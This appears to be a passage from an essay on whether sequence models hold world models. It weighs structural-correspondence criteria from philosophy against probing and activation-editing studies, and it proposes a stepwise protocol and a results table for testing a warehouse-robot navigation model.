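Shea's later chapter *Structural correspondence* illustrates the problem with the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London. Before anyone surveyed India, there was some way of pairing the pebbles with its towns, mountains and rivers so that the pebbles' arrangement matched theirs. The Survey of India's achievement was to produce a map on which the distance between two marks, which people can easily see, matches the distance between two places, which mattered to them.

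Vervet monkeys provide a more realistic example. They have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We can order the calls by how high off the ground each predator is usually found, so the set of calls matches a set of heights. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds without comparing it with the other calls. The monkey does not use the ordering, so the calls do not represent height.

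Each place cell in a rat's brain is most active in a particular location, and cells for neighboring locations tend to activate one another. According to *Structural correspondence*, the rat uses these links between cells to work out short routes, so the links represent which places are close together. More generally, a relation among a system's internal states can match a relation in the world. The chapter calls such a match exploitable if the system's processing responds systematically to the internal relation and the relation in the world matters for the system's tasks. The match gives the internal states their content only if it also helps to explain how the system succeeds.

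Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, turns this into two questions for experiments:

- *Causal sensitivity.* Does the relation among internal states affect later processing? The colors of neurons might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to differences in their color.
- *Success relevance.* Does the system do better because the match is good? By pure chance, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those distances, the asteroids do not explain how it catches flies.

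Success relevance is hard to establish for language models because text has its own structure. A model's activations may match the geography of the world only because they match how people write about it. Williams proposes editing the activations to fit either the real geography or the word statistics more closely, and checking which edit improves the model's answers more. This works only when the two differ, as they sometimes do. For example, writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra.

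Williams finds only part of this evidence in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. When they pushed activations away from the values a probe associated with a city's true coordinates, the models became worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations toward those values helped only slightly. The experiment tested the match with real geography but did not test the alternative, a match with word statistics.

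What counts as success also depends on how a model was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people kept writing "Warsaw" for a while. "Warsaw" would be the right continuation for a model trained only to predict text, but a mistake for one also trained to answer truthfully. Similarly, the random-walk taxi model succeeds when it takes a wandering route, because it learned to predict wandering routes, but an illegal move is a failure by either standard.

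Beckmann and colleagues say that the taxi model meets both conditions that philosophers discuss, because its activations match the street map and moving the taxi's encoded position changes the next move. The second result shows only that the network uses individual positions, whereas the philosophical condition concerns relations, in this case which street leads where. Williams makes the same criticism of a well-known study of factual knowledge in language models, which edited individual activations but not the relations between them.

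A stronger test would redirect one street inside the network, so that going north from intersection X activates Z instead of Y, and then check whether the next several moves fit the altered map. The maze experiments by Spies and colleagues came closer to this by switching individual connections on and off.

A linear readout also predicts the latitude and longitude of intersections from the taxi model's vectors for them, with an R² of 0.988. It does much worse on an untrained copy of the model. Beckmann and colleagues note that they have not shown that this spatial layout affects the model's moves, although its goal compass does.

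Artiga (2026) describes the wider view behind these criteria, that using a structural match is a key part of what makes a mechanism a clear case of representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, objects that such mechanisms also occur in plants, so they are not distinctively mental. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, say that a system can have internal states with content without understanding language or being conscious. A network could therefore have a world model in this sense even if it understands nothing.

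### What each approach offers on its own

Behavioral tests work on closed models, and they don't require researchers to guess how a model encodes the state. Othello-GPT's compression score, for example, does not depend on whether it records disks by color or by owner. Behavioral tests also measure the consequences users care about. If a probe finds the wrong position 1 percent of the time, researchers still can't tell how many trips will fail, because many wrong positions lead to legal moves, but one serious error can ruin a trip.

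When a taxi fails to arrive, studying the activations can show whether the error was in the map, the position or the sense of direction. Internal studies can also find structure that does not show in a model's outputs, such as the usable list of connections inside the maze model that failed on longer prompts.

### A protocol for a new model

Suppose a company trains a sequence model to direct robots around a warehouse. The model has learned only from records of past trips, each with a start, a destination and a list of turns. Researchers with full access to the model could proceed as follows:

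1. **Set the terms.** Use the floor plan to list the states and legal moves. Decide on the pass marks before running any tests. Write simple programs that follow stored routes, cached values or a sense of direction, and put them through the planned tests. A test that they pass cannot distinguish the model from them.
2. **Keep the tests separate from the training data.** Leave some pairs of start and destination out of training, and generate the test trips after training ends. If the training records include blocked aisles, leave out some of those too.
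3. **Test the behavior.** Measure compression and distinction at several thresholds, force detours, announce blocked aisles if the model can take such information, and let an adversary search for failures. Report familiar and unfamiliar histories separately.
4. **Look for the structure.** Train probes at every layer to read the robot's junction, its coordinates and the direction of its destination. Compare them with probes on an untrained copy, and use control tasks where suitable ones exist.
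5. **Edit it.** Move the robot's encoded position, then redirect an aisle, and predict the next several moves before looking at them. Make random edits of the same size for comparison.
6. **Trace the failures.** In each failed trip, find the first point at which the decoded position or direction is wrong, or the model makes a bad move although both are right.
7. **Repair and retest.** Change the step that seems to be at fault, for example by training on more long trips, and repeat the behavioral tests on new trips. If the explanation is right, the failures attributed to that step should become rarer.

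An edit's success can depend on its strength. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the taxi's encoded position, they tried 25 combinations of strengths on 200 scenes, and the success rate ranged from 49 to 93 percent. Researchers should therefore choose the strength on one set of trips and report results on another. A failed edit is weak evidence until they have tried several layers and strengths.

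The results of steps 3 to 5 can form six patterns, because researchers can only edit a structure that they have found:

| Hard behavioral tests | Structure found | Edits work as predicted | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Yes | Yes | The model uses the structure reliably in the range tested | Longer trips and a stronger adversary |
| Pass | Yes | No | The model relies on something else, or on another copy of the structure | Other layers, and deletion of every readable copy |
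| Pass | No | – | The model encodes the state in an unexpected way, or has rules that are good enough for these tests | Other descriptions of the state, and tests on which such rules fail |
| Fail | Yes | Yes | The model uses the structure, but tracking, planning or reading the input goes wrong | The point at which each trip fails |
| Fail | Yes | No | The structure may be a by-product that the model does not use | Other layers and strengths, and a simpler task |
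| Fail | No | – | The model probably lacks the structure, at least in the forms tried | A fairer test that removes the most likely obstacle |

The random-walk taxi model fits the row for a failed test with a structure that responds to edits. The last row gives the strongest evidence against a world model, but that evidence still depends on the researchers' guesses about how the model might encode the warehouse.

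One model may fit several rows of the table. For example, the taxi models trained on shortest paths encoded direction well but position weakly. Researchers should therefore fill in the table separately for position, connections and direction, and for familiar and unfamiliar trips.

Outsiders who test a closed model can complete only the behavioral part, so a pass would be consistent with any of the first three rows, and a failure with any of the last three.
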